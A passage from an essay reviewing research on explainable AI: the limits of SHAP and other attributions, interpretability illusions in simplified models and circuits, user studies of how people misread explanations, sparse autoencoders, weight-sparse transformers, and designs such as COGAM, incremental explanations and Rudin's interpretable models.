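In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove general results about when explanations are informative. They call an explanation informative only if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases, given the prediction the reader has seen and what the reader already knows about the model. A model's slopes at one point are not informative if the reader knows only that the model is a smooth function, and SHAP values are not informative if the reader knows only that it is a decision tree. Both become informative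 once the reader also knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its slopes and curvature are small or that the tree has few levels.

People can therefore infer a lot from a list of weights if they assume that the model is nearly linear, but their inferences are only as reliable as that assumption. The proofs concern what a reader can deduce with certainty. In practice, many models behave fairly regularly, and a reader who guesses on that basis may often be right.

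A positive SHAP contribution doesn't always mean that increasing an input will increase the output, because the contribution is not a slope. Suppose a model uses one input, x, to give applicants a score of x × (10 − x), and SHAP compares each applicant with a baseline of the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10. The average score over that baseline is 15. At x = 6 the score is 24, so the SHAP contribution of x is +9. But raising x to 7 lowers the score to 21, so an applicant would be wrong to take the +9 as a reason to increase x.

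In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that someone who has only a feature's attribution can't reliably do better than guessing whether raising that feature would raise or lower the model's output. The theorem covers SHAP and other methods whose contributions add up to the difference between the output and an average, when the model belongs to a sufficiently flexible class, such as most neural networks. A contribution of zero also doesn't show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's results. The inference may have been correct, but the values alone could not justify it.

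The theorem concerns whether a rule for reading attributions works for every model in the class. A rule could fail that test and still be right most of the time, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance, both for randomly chosen polynomials and on eight standard datasets. They found that the methods could fail there too. The attributions are reliable for linear models, however.

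### Familiar cases and new ones

In the stand-in example, A matched P for 95% of applicants. If the lender expands to a city where A matches P only half the time, the explanation's fidelity will fall from 95% to 50% there, even though neither the model nor the explanation has changed. A fidelity score therefore applies only to cases like the ones used to measure it.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with small language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained networks on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket has to match the right opening one. The strings had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Researchers often simplify such a network's internal representations to make it easier to interpret. Friedman and colleagues made several simplified versions and checked how often the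 predictions of these versions matched those of the full network.

One simplified version compressed part of the network's representations to as few as four dimensions. On strings with familiar patterns of nesting, its predictions almost always matched the network's. On unfamiliar patterns, the network still got nearly everything right, but the simplified version often gave different answers, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the network. Another version let the network attend to only one earlier symbol at a time. It matched the network well until the nesting was deeper than any in training, and then did slightly better, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated the network.

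The researchers repeated the test with networks trained on Java to predict the next character in computer code. The simplified versions matched the original networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. When the researchers simplified one component, the two versions agreed on 75% of such characters in Java, but on as few as 61% in another language. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so the match does not always get worse on unfamiliar code.

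Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the features that stand out most in familiar data. For the brackets, these included whether a bracket's level was odd or even, which was usually enough to find its partner. The original network also used finer distinctions that the simplified version lost, and these mattered more for new patterns. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the effect may differ in large models. The study shows that a simplified model can be wrong about new cases, but it had no human participants, so it does not show that anyone would have believed the model.

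Later work has found similar problems in circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers believe perform a particular task. To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network and check whether the circuit can still perform the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of versions of the same task, such as one with active sentences and one with passive sentences, across three language models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked for the other version. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7, neither did. One circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that task, where 1 matches the full model's performance, but only 0.27 on recalling the eighth.

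*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites reports that when a network's activity was described with a few features from a large dictionary, those features did worse on unfamiliar data than representations that were not sparse.

A simplification can fail on familiar data too, if the cases it gets wrong are rare. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is Mary. Several circuits, which are subsets of the network, were tested with the rest of the network disabled in one standard way. They gave the same answer as the full model in 97.3% to 99.5% of the cases the model got right, but in only 11.4% to 41.7% of the cases the model got wrong.

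A simplified explanation can miss most of a model's mistakes with little effect on its overall fidelity score. In one test with 26,000 sentences, the model made 225 mistakes, and a well-known circuit reproduced about 32 of them. Missing the other 193 lowers the circuit's overall fidelity by less than one percentage point. When the researchers restored some of the components that the circuit had left out, it reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes and matched only slightly fewer of the right answers, so those components had contributed to the mistakes.

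The difference was smaller on some other tasks, and one circuit matched the model's mistakes slightly better than its correct answers. On some tasks, part of the difference arose because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, which are harder to reproduce anyway. But when a model is rarely wrong, any kind of explanation can match it closely overall and still fail to reproduce most of its mistakes. For example, a three-factor formula could match 98% of the decisions made by a lender's model and still miss most of the wrong ones, which are the decisions a loan officer most needs to understand.

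The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) concludes that checking an explanation only on the data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends treating explanations as hypotheses that should predict when a model will fail.

### What readers infer

The proofs and simulations show that some conclusions don't follow from a simplified explanation, and user studies test whether readers draw those conclusions anyway. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct of these studies. It had 200 participants in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw four kinds of explanation for simple models that predicted the risk of a disease. All the explanations were faithful, so any misunderstanding had to come from how people read them.

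For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation could settle only one of them. When the explanation was a chart of how important each medical measurement was to the model overall, 68% correctly judged the statement that the chart could settle. Far fewer correctly judged the other statement, that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how much these measurements mattered but not whether raising them would raise or lower the predicted risk. People who answered "true" or "false" to this statement were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

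With counterfactual explanations, 39% of people recognised what the explanations did not show, a significantly higher share than for any other kind, although only 53% correctly judged what they did show. So the explanations that people found easiest to understand were among those they most often read too much into. However, 39% is not much better than guessing among three answers. "Cannot infer" was also always the right answer for statements about what an explanation did not show, and people may avoid it because it feels like giving up. There were few statements for each kind of explanation, so some of the differences may come from how hard the statements were.

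Other studies suggest the same, but they are smaller or less complete. Preliminary results in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) suggest that explanations made people feel better able to change an algorithm's decision but hardly improved their scores on a test of this ability. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that assessed requests for a higher credit limit. Participants usually understood what an explanation contained, but when they needed information it left out, they often made a plausible assumption without noticing. For example, some took the shape of a feature's curve as evidence of the feature's importance.

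Understanding an explanation can also protect people from trusting a biased model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP, on non-experts. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they noticed the bias. Trust also fell when the researchers redesigned the displays to be easier to understand, which showed that better understanding caused the drop. The law students likewise distrusted the bail model whenever they saw race and gender named. A simple explanation can expose a problem or hide it, depending largely on whether it includes the feature that causes the problem.

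None of these user studies isolated the effect of sparsity or linearity. For instance, none compared the predictions of the lender's decision made by a group shown three of ten contributions with those made by a group shown all ten. The studies also did not measure whether people who like short or linear explanations are misled more often. The claim that a preference for such explanations makes non-experts easier to mislead is therefore only an inference from separate findings.

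It is reasonable to infer that a preference for simple explanations leads people to misread local slopes, because people tend to extend straight lines too far. The inference is weaker for truncated lists, since many people would rather see six factors than three. But a short list can mislead even people who would prefer a longer one. An applicant who receives three reasons usually has no other information about the model and may never learn that there were seven more.

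## Do interpretability researchers favour methods that suit human taste?

Herman warned in 2017 that human taste could influence an explanation before its recipient reads it, if researchers promote the methods whose results people like best. A loan applicant, for example, has to take whatever explanation the lender's software gives, but its developers had many explanation methods to choose from.

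### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman calls a method descriptive if it produces the explanation with the highest fidelity possible in a given form, such as a decision tree. A persuasive method gives up some fidelity to suit the user's preferences, expectations or knowledge. Herman counts simplification as one of the most common persuasive steps. For example, a researcher might fit a tree with 40 levels of questions and then cut everything below the tenth level so people can follow it.

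The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because Herman allows a size limit to be part of the form. The best possible tree with fewer than ten levels then counts as descriptive, even if someone chose the limit to help the reader. LIME penalises complexity, so it could go in either category.

Herman worries that explanations across the field could gradually become more agreeable and less faithful without anyone intending it. Researchers test their methods on people, who better understand and trust explanations that match their expectations. Methods that produce such explanations therefore score higher, get published and serve as models for later work. Herman calls the human tendencies behind this "implicit human cognitive bias", but offers no data and presents the argument only as a possibility.

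Researchers seldom test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a study with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search identified such studies only by certain phrases in titles and abstracts, but Suh and colleagues point out that even ten times as many would be just 7%. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at major conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found user studies in 22%, with little change over the years.

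Human taste can still affect which methods succeed, because researchers share it. A third of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed offered only reasonable-looking examples as evidence. Among papers that reported measurements, one of the most common measures was how well explanations agreed with prior knowledge or expectations. Some papers also scored explanations on size, which builds in a preference for short ones.

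When researchers do ask people, they often ask the wrong question. Suh and colleagues found that many studies only asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that satisfaction cannot be the only standard, and distinguish fidelity from "persuasibility", how easily people understand and respond to an explanation. In a 2020 study by Buçinca and others, for example, participants preferred and trusted one of two decision aids but performed better with the other.

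Even if ratings decided which methods stay in use, they might not favour sparse ones. Herman's argument implies a drift towards whatever people like, and Ramon's respondents preferred explanations with six factors to those with three.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to measuring drift. It studies a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and pick out the sentences that support each answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by how closely their answers and sentences match those that human annotators chose. Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. Over successive 12-month periods, the correlation between the leaderboard score and people's ratings fell from moderately positive to weak or negative.

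This fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. But with only ten real systems and five raters for each, the decline could be chance. It also differs from Herman's drift, in which human ratings would rise over the years while fidelity stagnated or fell. Here, developers pursued an automatic score, and people's ratings did not rise with it. None of these studies tracked both human ratings and fidelity, so Herman's drift is plausible but has not been measured.

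### When readers already know the answer

There is better evidence that people's beliefs can affect which method looks best. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. For example, people reject the argument "all birds are animals, no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" more often than the same argument about cats, although both are valid.

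González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether this bias affects comparisons of explanation methods. They used models that answer questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. One model did this well, while a deliberately bad one had learned to pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. In the first experiment, 123 participants tried to predict which words a model would select.

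Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw the ten words that mattered most according to one of two methods. The gradient method measures how much the model's output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word. Integrated gradients adds up these responses along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer correctly.

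| Model and passages | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model, with a distracting sentence | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Bad model | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Bad model, with a distracting sentence | 12% | 72% | 63% |

A researcher who tested only the good model would probably choose integrated gradients, while one who tested only the bad model would choose plain gradients. Integrated gradients' five-point lead with the good model may be chance, but plain gradients' 11-point lead with the bad model was statistically significant. González and colleagues attribute the reversal to belief bias. People can often predict a good model's answer by working out the right answer themselves, but this doesn't help with a bad model.

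In a second experiment, 48 people saw explanations from two models and chose the one they expected to perform better. When one model was good and the other very bad, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. This difference was not reliable. When the weaker model was mediocre, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. Ribeiro and colleagues' original test of LIME had compared only two models that were easy to tell apart.

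In the harder comparison, about half the comments on integrated gradients were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients was the more faithful method. If it was, the more faithful method lost the comparison because its explanations looked wrong, as Herman feared. Both methods highlighted ten words, however, so the comparison doesn't test whether people favour shorter explanations.

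### Looking for straight lines inside a network

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks rarely need ratings from users, but many also look for sparse, linear structure. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates at every layer. We can think of an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The linear representation hypothesis makes two claims about this space, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) separate in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. One is that each concept has its own direction, so that moving a point along that direction adds more of the concept. The other is that every activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large number:

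activation = a₁ × direction₁ + a₂ × direction₂ + … , where most of the amounts a are zero

If the hypothesis is right, a sentence about a flight to Paris on Monday might have non-zero amounts for the concepts of flights, Paris and Monday, and zero for tens of thousands of others. Researchers call these concepts features.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find the directions. Its first half turns an activation into a much longer list of amounts, most of them zero. Its second half multiplies each amount by a direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. In the standard version, training minimises:

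loss = squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × sum of the amounts

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on 2,304-dimensional activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, allowing between 80 and 320 features to be active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards sparsity whether or not the model's own computation is sparse, so a sparse description is not in itself evidence that the computation is sparse. Better evidence comes from testing whether the autoencoder's features predict or change what the model does.

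Some interpretability researchers do favour methods that suit human taste. Engels and colleagues cite work that found single directions for whether a statement is true, for latitude and longitude, and for the positions on an Othello board. Autoencoders have also found features for DNA sequences and legal language, and developers have used them to debug models in public use. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B as it completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the activation along a direction linked to "early" moved the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier, and pushing it the other way moved the time 1.1 hours later. A random push of the same size had almost no effect.

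### Circles, curves and missed features

Days of the week fit badly on a straight line, because Sunday is next to Monday but would sit at the opposite end. Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in order around a circle. A position on a circle needs two numbers to describe it, so the day is not a one-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation separates it into parts that vary independently or never occur together.

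They then tested whether models use the circle by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in it with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, so finding a neat shape in a model doesn't show that the model can use it.

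The circle contradicts only the claim that every concept has a single direction. An activation can still be a sum of a few features if some of them need two numbers to describe. Engels and colleagues found few other clear examples among 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2, and could not tell whether few exist or their method had missed them. Their work is also evidence against the idea that researchers find only what they hope to find, because they found the circle using a tool designed around single directions.

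Researchers can also find circular explanations as tempting as linear ones. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on the circle of weekdays, which suggested that points between two days represent times in between. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as much as phrases that don't give a time, such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

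Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's circle of days works more like seven separate states than a continuous scale. When they moved activations steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Days are already separate, so this may not be true of continuous properties such as temperature or colour.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that those concepts lie along curves or curved surfaces in the same model. They show that an autoencoder can rebuild the points on a curve accurately while dividing the curve among many overlapping features. Someone who inspects one feature at a time might find a detector for mild weather and never notice that it is part of a temperature scale. Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several disappointing results,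 including that autoencoders find different features each time researchers train them and that changing a single feature often fails to steer a model.

A sparse method can miss most of the features even when its assumptions are correct, so curves can't account for all the failures. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations that fitted the linear hypothesis perfectly, each a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known features. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones.

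On a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. The restricted versions did nearly as well, scoring 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of making precise changes to the model's behaviour. So features can look meaningful and pass standard tests even when the autoencoder has learned little about their directions or what activates them. This doesn't prove that ordinary autoencoders find nothing real, because the restricted versions could still learn in other ways.

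The search for sparse, linear structure therefore reflects researchers' preferences but also leads to discoveries. Researchers chose the form of the autoencoder's results in advance, but they discovered that one direction shifts a train's departure time and that the days of the week form a circle that a model uses in its calculations.

### Building sparsity into the model

Researchers can also train a model to be sparse, instead of looking for a sparse description of an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

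They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The circuit that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the one in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text.

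Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were both sufficient and necessary. The model could still do a task when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but did much worse when they removed the circuit and kept the rest. Another circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. A longer text should weaken that signal, so they predicted that the full model would fail on longer lists, and it did.

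These explanations are short because the model has few connections, so they need not leave out a complicated mechanism. But the model is less capable for its size. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They studied only three circuits by hand, and chose ones that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights, and reports that a substantial share of the non-zero ones have an interpretable role, far more than in ordinary models.

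The researchers imposed the sparsity, so this doesn't show that ordinary models are sparse. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on longer lists, which suggests that the two kinds of model may have something in common. Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with translations between their activations, but the results are preliminary.

### Simplicity as a scientific virtue

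A preference for simplicity may also be sound scientific practice. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanatory values, the qualities scientists happen to prize, from explanatory virtues, which make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider simplicity a virtue. One reason to agree is that Bayesian inference penalises flexible hypotheses.

This defence supports choosing the simpler of two accounts of a network when both fit its behaviour equally well. A persuasive explanation in Herman's sense is simpler because it fits less well, so the defence can't justify it.

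It also matters how researchers measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one autoencoder describes an activation with ten features from a list of 1,024, and another uses nine from a list of 65,536. The second description has fewer features, but naming them takes more bits. Each feature takes 10 bits to pick from the shorter list and 16 from the longer one, for a total of 100 bits in the first description and 144 in the second.

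Ordinary sparse autoencoders use the first measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to the second solved several problems, including a tendency to split one feature into needlessly narrow ones. They still regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question, so taste could still influence which measure researchers choose.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, which they define with a score:

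score = log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers its score. Explanations from sparse autoencoders may not always meet this standard. Some features have little effect on the model's output, so a researcher could alter them without noticeably lowering the score.

### Tests that do not depend on liking

Expert approval is not enough to settle which explanation is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that gave apparently valid explanations of the same model on the same task, but with incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the model on every possible input would give its exact accuracy but take an enormous amount of computation. With a good explanation, one can prove a minimum accuracy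 nearly as high using much less computation, whether or not anyone finds the explanation appealing. Nobody yet knows how to make this work for large models.

Other tests are easier to run. Nauta and colleagues list many, including one in which researchers scramble a model's weights and check whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it can't reflect what the model had learned, though an explanation that changes may still be wrong. Researchers can also train a model on artificial data that requires a known kind of reasoning, then check whether the explanation recovers that reasoning. Comparing a method with the random versions that Korznikov and colleagues used is also useful, because barely beating them is weak evidence that the method works.

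Herman suggests keeping taste out of the first stage of the work. Researchers would build the most faithful explanation they can in terms people understand, test it without users, and only then simplify it. Another of Herman's proposals is to state the influence of users' expectations openly, by adding a term to the quantity that the method minimises:

C × sum of (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

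C runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly users trust their own judgement. Setting it to 0 removes their expectations, which are hard to know in advance, from the calculation.

Automatic tests also have weaknesses. Many delete the words that an explanation marks as important and measure how much the model's output changes. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that researchers can raise such scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on the original texts, by making the model behave differently whenever words are missing. A result like the one with the long lists would be harder to fake, because the explanation predicted a failure on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

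## How can an explanation be kept short without misleading?

Herman advises building the most faithful explanation first and simplifying it afterwards, but doesn't specify how to simplify it. Designers can give detail only for the factors that need it, add exceptions to a simple rule, or give ranges instead of single values. They can also replace the model with one that people can read directly. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, mostly with house prices and mostly by asking whether people could follow a model or predict its output. These studies provide weaker evidence about whether people notice the model's mistakes.

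### Keeping only the useful curves

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) starts from additive models that, like the pneumonia model, give each input its own curve. Curves often fit the data better than single weights do, but a dozen of them take a lot of effort to read. The method keeps some curves, replaces each of the others with a single weight and drops the least useful inputs.

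To compare versions, the researchers needed a measure of mental effort. They divided each curve into sections wherever it changed direction, so a line that rises, falls and rises again has three. They drew straight-line effects either as line graphs or as "lollipops", dots whose position on a scale shows the weight. Then they timed 305 people who studied one of 27 sets of charts for a memory test, and fitted this formula:

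log(reading time) = 0.039 × curve sections + 0.071 × straight-line graphs + 0.048 × lollipops + other terms

A typical curve in that study had between three and four sections, so it added about as much to the formula as three lollipops. But the formula accounted for only about a third of the variation in reading times, and most of the curves had a similar number of sections. In the original fit, for the same number of curves, more sections went with shorter reading times, the opposite of what the measure implies. The study therefore supports counting curves and weights, but not the sections within each curve.

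COGAM fits many versions of a model and shows how accurate each is and how much effort it takes to read, so a designer can choose between them. It simplifies a model by dropping the inputs that predict the outcome least well and straightening curves that were already nearly straight. How much accuracy a model loses this way depends on the data. On two of four datasets, some versions were as accurate as the full set of curves but took about as little effort to read as a short list of weights. On a third, the versions that took less effort were also less accurate. On the fourth, house prices in Ames, Iowa, the weights predicted slightly better than the curves.

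In the main user study, people saw either a sparse list of weights, a full set of curves or a COGAM mixture for a model of Boston house prices. They read the mixture as quickly as the weights and remembered it as well, and did better on both counts than people who had the full curves. They then looked at the charts again and worked out how much the price would change if one factor changed. People with the full curves were the most accurate at this, people with the weights were the least accurate, and the COGAM group came in between. One participant complained that the weights "relied on me doing a large portion of the math". (The paper contradicts itself about which format people found easiest to understand.)

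This was a favourable test, because the researchers chose a mixture that their simulations had predicted would do well. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who started the survey passed a chart-reading test, so many loan applicants might struggle with all three formats. The charts also showed how the simple model itself worked, so the study can't show whether a mixture like this would mislead people about a more complicated model.

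### A simple rule with exceptions

Another way to describe a curve is to use straight lines and tell people where they change. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) did this for an AI that priced houses in King County, Washington, from four features. The AI was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. The explanation gives a set of weights for houses with less than 2,500 square feet of living area, then lists only the changes for larger houses. In one example, each extra 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house, and $120,000 more than that to the price of a larger one.

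The method chooses the weights and the changes by minimising:

squared gaps between the explanation's prices and the AI's + λ × total size of the changes

A higher λ makes more of the weights the same for both kinds of house, so people have less to remember, but the explanation matches the AI less closely. The table compares this format with three others by their average gap from the AI's price.

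| Explanation | Smaller houses | Larger houses |
|---|---|---|
| One formula for all houses | $54,300 | $107,000 |
| One formula plus changes for larger houses | $41,300 | $87,700 |
| Two separate formulas | $35,100 | $85,100 |
| A new LIME explanation for each house | $26,900 | $47,000 |

In the user study, 160 people each predicted the AI's price for 30 houses. They predicted each price first without an explanation for that house and then with one. People who had the single formula did worst both times. Their average error was about $270,000 without the explanation and $145,000 with it, compared with $173,000 and $66,000 for the other three groups combined. LIME helped while people could see it. But its weights changed from house to house, and people who had learned from it were worse at predicting the AI's price for large houses without seeing an explanation than people who had learned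 either two-part explanation.

People who had seen only the list of changes predicted about as well as people who had seen two separate formulas, and did so faster. The groups with the single formula or the list of changes took 47 seconds per unaided prediction, while the other two groups took 56. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly between groups, so people who had the single formula apparently didn't realise how poorly it served them.

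Most of the 14 students in an earlier round of interviews preferred weights that varied with the kind of house. One disagreed and found fixed weights "more intuitive and similar to how many people think". The majority's preference fits Lim and Oppenheimer's finding that people expect complicated things to have complicated explanations.

This is the best evidence here that a slightly longer explanation can give people a more accurate picture of a model. But the researchers tested only one split, and they acknowledge that more splits would give people more to learn. They also asked people to predict the price the AI would give, not to judge when it was wrong.

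### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual explanation usually gives one alternative, such as "the AI would have valued this house €50,000 lower if it had 90 square metres of living space". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 85 to 95 square metres. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared the two in an experiment on Dutch house prices. They assigned 236 people to one of four groups: interval counterfactuals, single-value counterfactuals, SHAP scores or no explanation.

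For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and estimated the true price. People given interval explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given no explanation, while people given the other two kinds of explanation did not. But the three kinds did not differ significantly from each other, and the result for single values only just missed significance (p = 0.079). The study is therefore weak evidence that intervals work better than single values, although the paper describes intervals as clearly superior.

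To test whether participants had learned how the AI worked, the study asked them to predict the AI's price for the next 20 houses without seeing an explanation. No group did reliably better than any other. The benefit therefore appeared only when people were using the AI's advice on a particular house.

In the last part, participants chose whether to estimate each price themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. People tended to make larger errors with their own estimates, so choosing the AI was usually sensible. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they can't tell whether the extra trust was justified or would also have led people to follow a bad model.

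### Adding a line about what is missing

A designer could also keep the short list and add a line about what it leaves out. In the earlier example, a lender refused a loan but listed only contributions of +0.30, +0.20 and +0.10. The software could add "seven other factors together: −0.63". The applicant could then see that the total was −0.03 and that the list omitted the reasons for refusal. They still wouldn't know those reasons, so a better list would name some of them.

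None of the three studies above tested a line like this. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's participants stopped neglecting absent causes when each had a name and an effect, which suggests that people might notice omitted factors if the list included a total for them. This is only an analogy, because the participants chose between explanations and did not read a shortened one.

Another option is to show people an explanation's fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the model's. Bo and colleagues showed every group the gap between the explanation's price and the AI's, so their study didn't test whether this helped. Readers can tell from the gap for one house that the explanation fits that house badly, which they can't tell from an average score. But neither measure would reveal that an explanation uses a stand-in for what the model uses, because the explanation and the model would still agree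 in most cases.

Specific warnings seem more promising than general ones. The two-part explanations told people where one set of weights stopped applying, although the benefit may have come from the second set of weights rather than the marked boundary. In the apartment study, a message about an odd layout removed the disadvantage of visible weights for one apartment. But the general warning about correlations evidently didn't protect the law students who judged the bail model. Showing people arguments for and against an answer also gives them a specific reason for doubt, and it led them to accept fewer wrong answers than one-sided arguments did.

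### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes replacing black box models with inherently interpretable ones. She argues that a post hoc explanation can't match a complicated model perfectly, because it would then be the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which. An inherently interpretable model doesn't have this mismatch, because its own rules or weights are the explanation.

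Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A learning program called CORELS produced a model with three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
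- anyone with more than three earlier offences

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. CORELS finds such rules by minimising:

share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If the penalty for each rule, λ, is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. The penalty keeps the model short, but the search is much harder than fitting an ordinary model.

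A short model is also easier to use correctly. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a three-rule model, judges could see that this factor was missing and allow for it.

In the COMPAS case, race may also be a stand-in for other features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores that used race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with it. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations". That name would be more accurate, but nobody in these studies tested whether it would change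 what readers infer.

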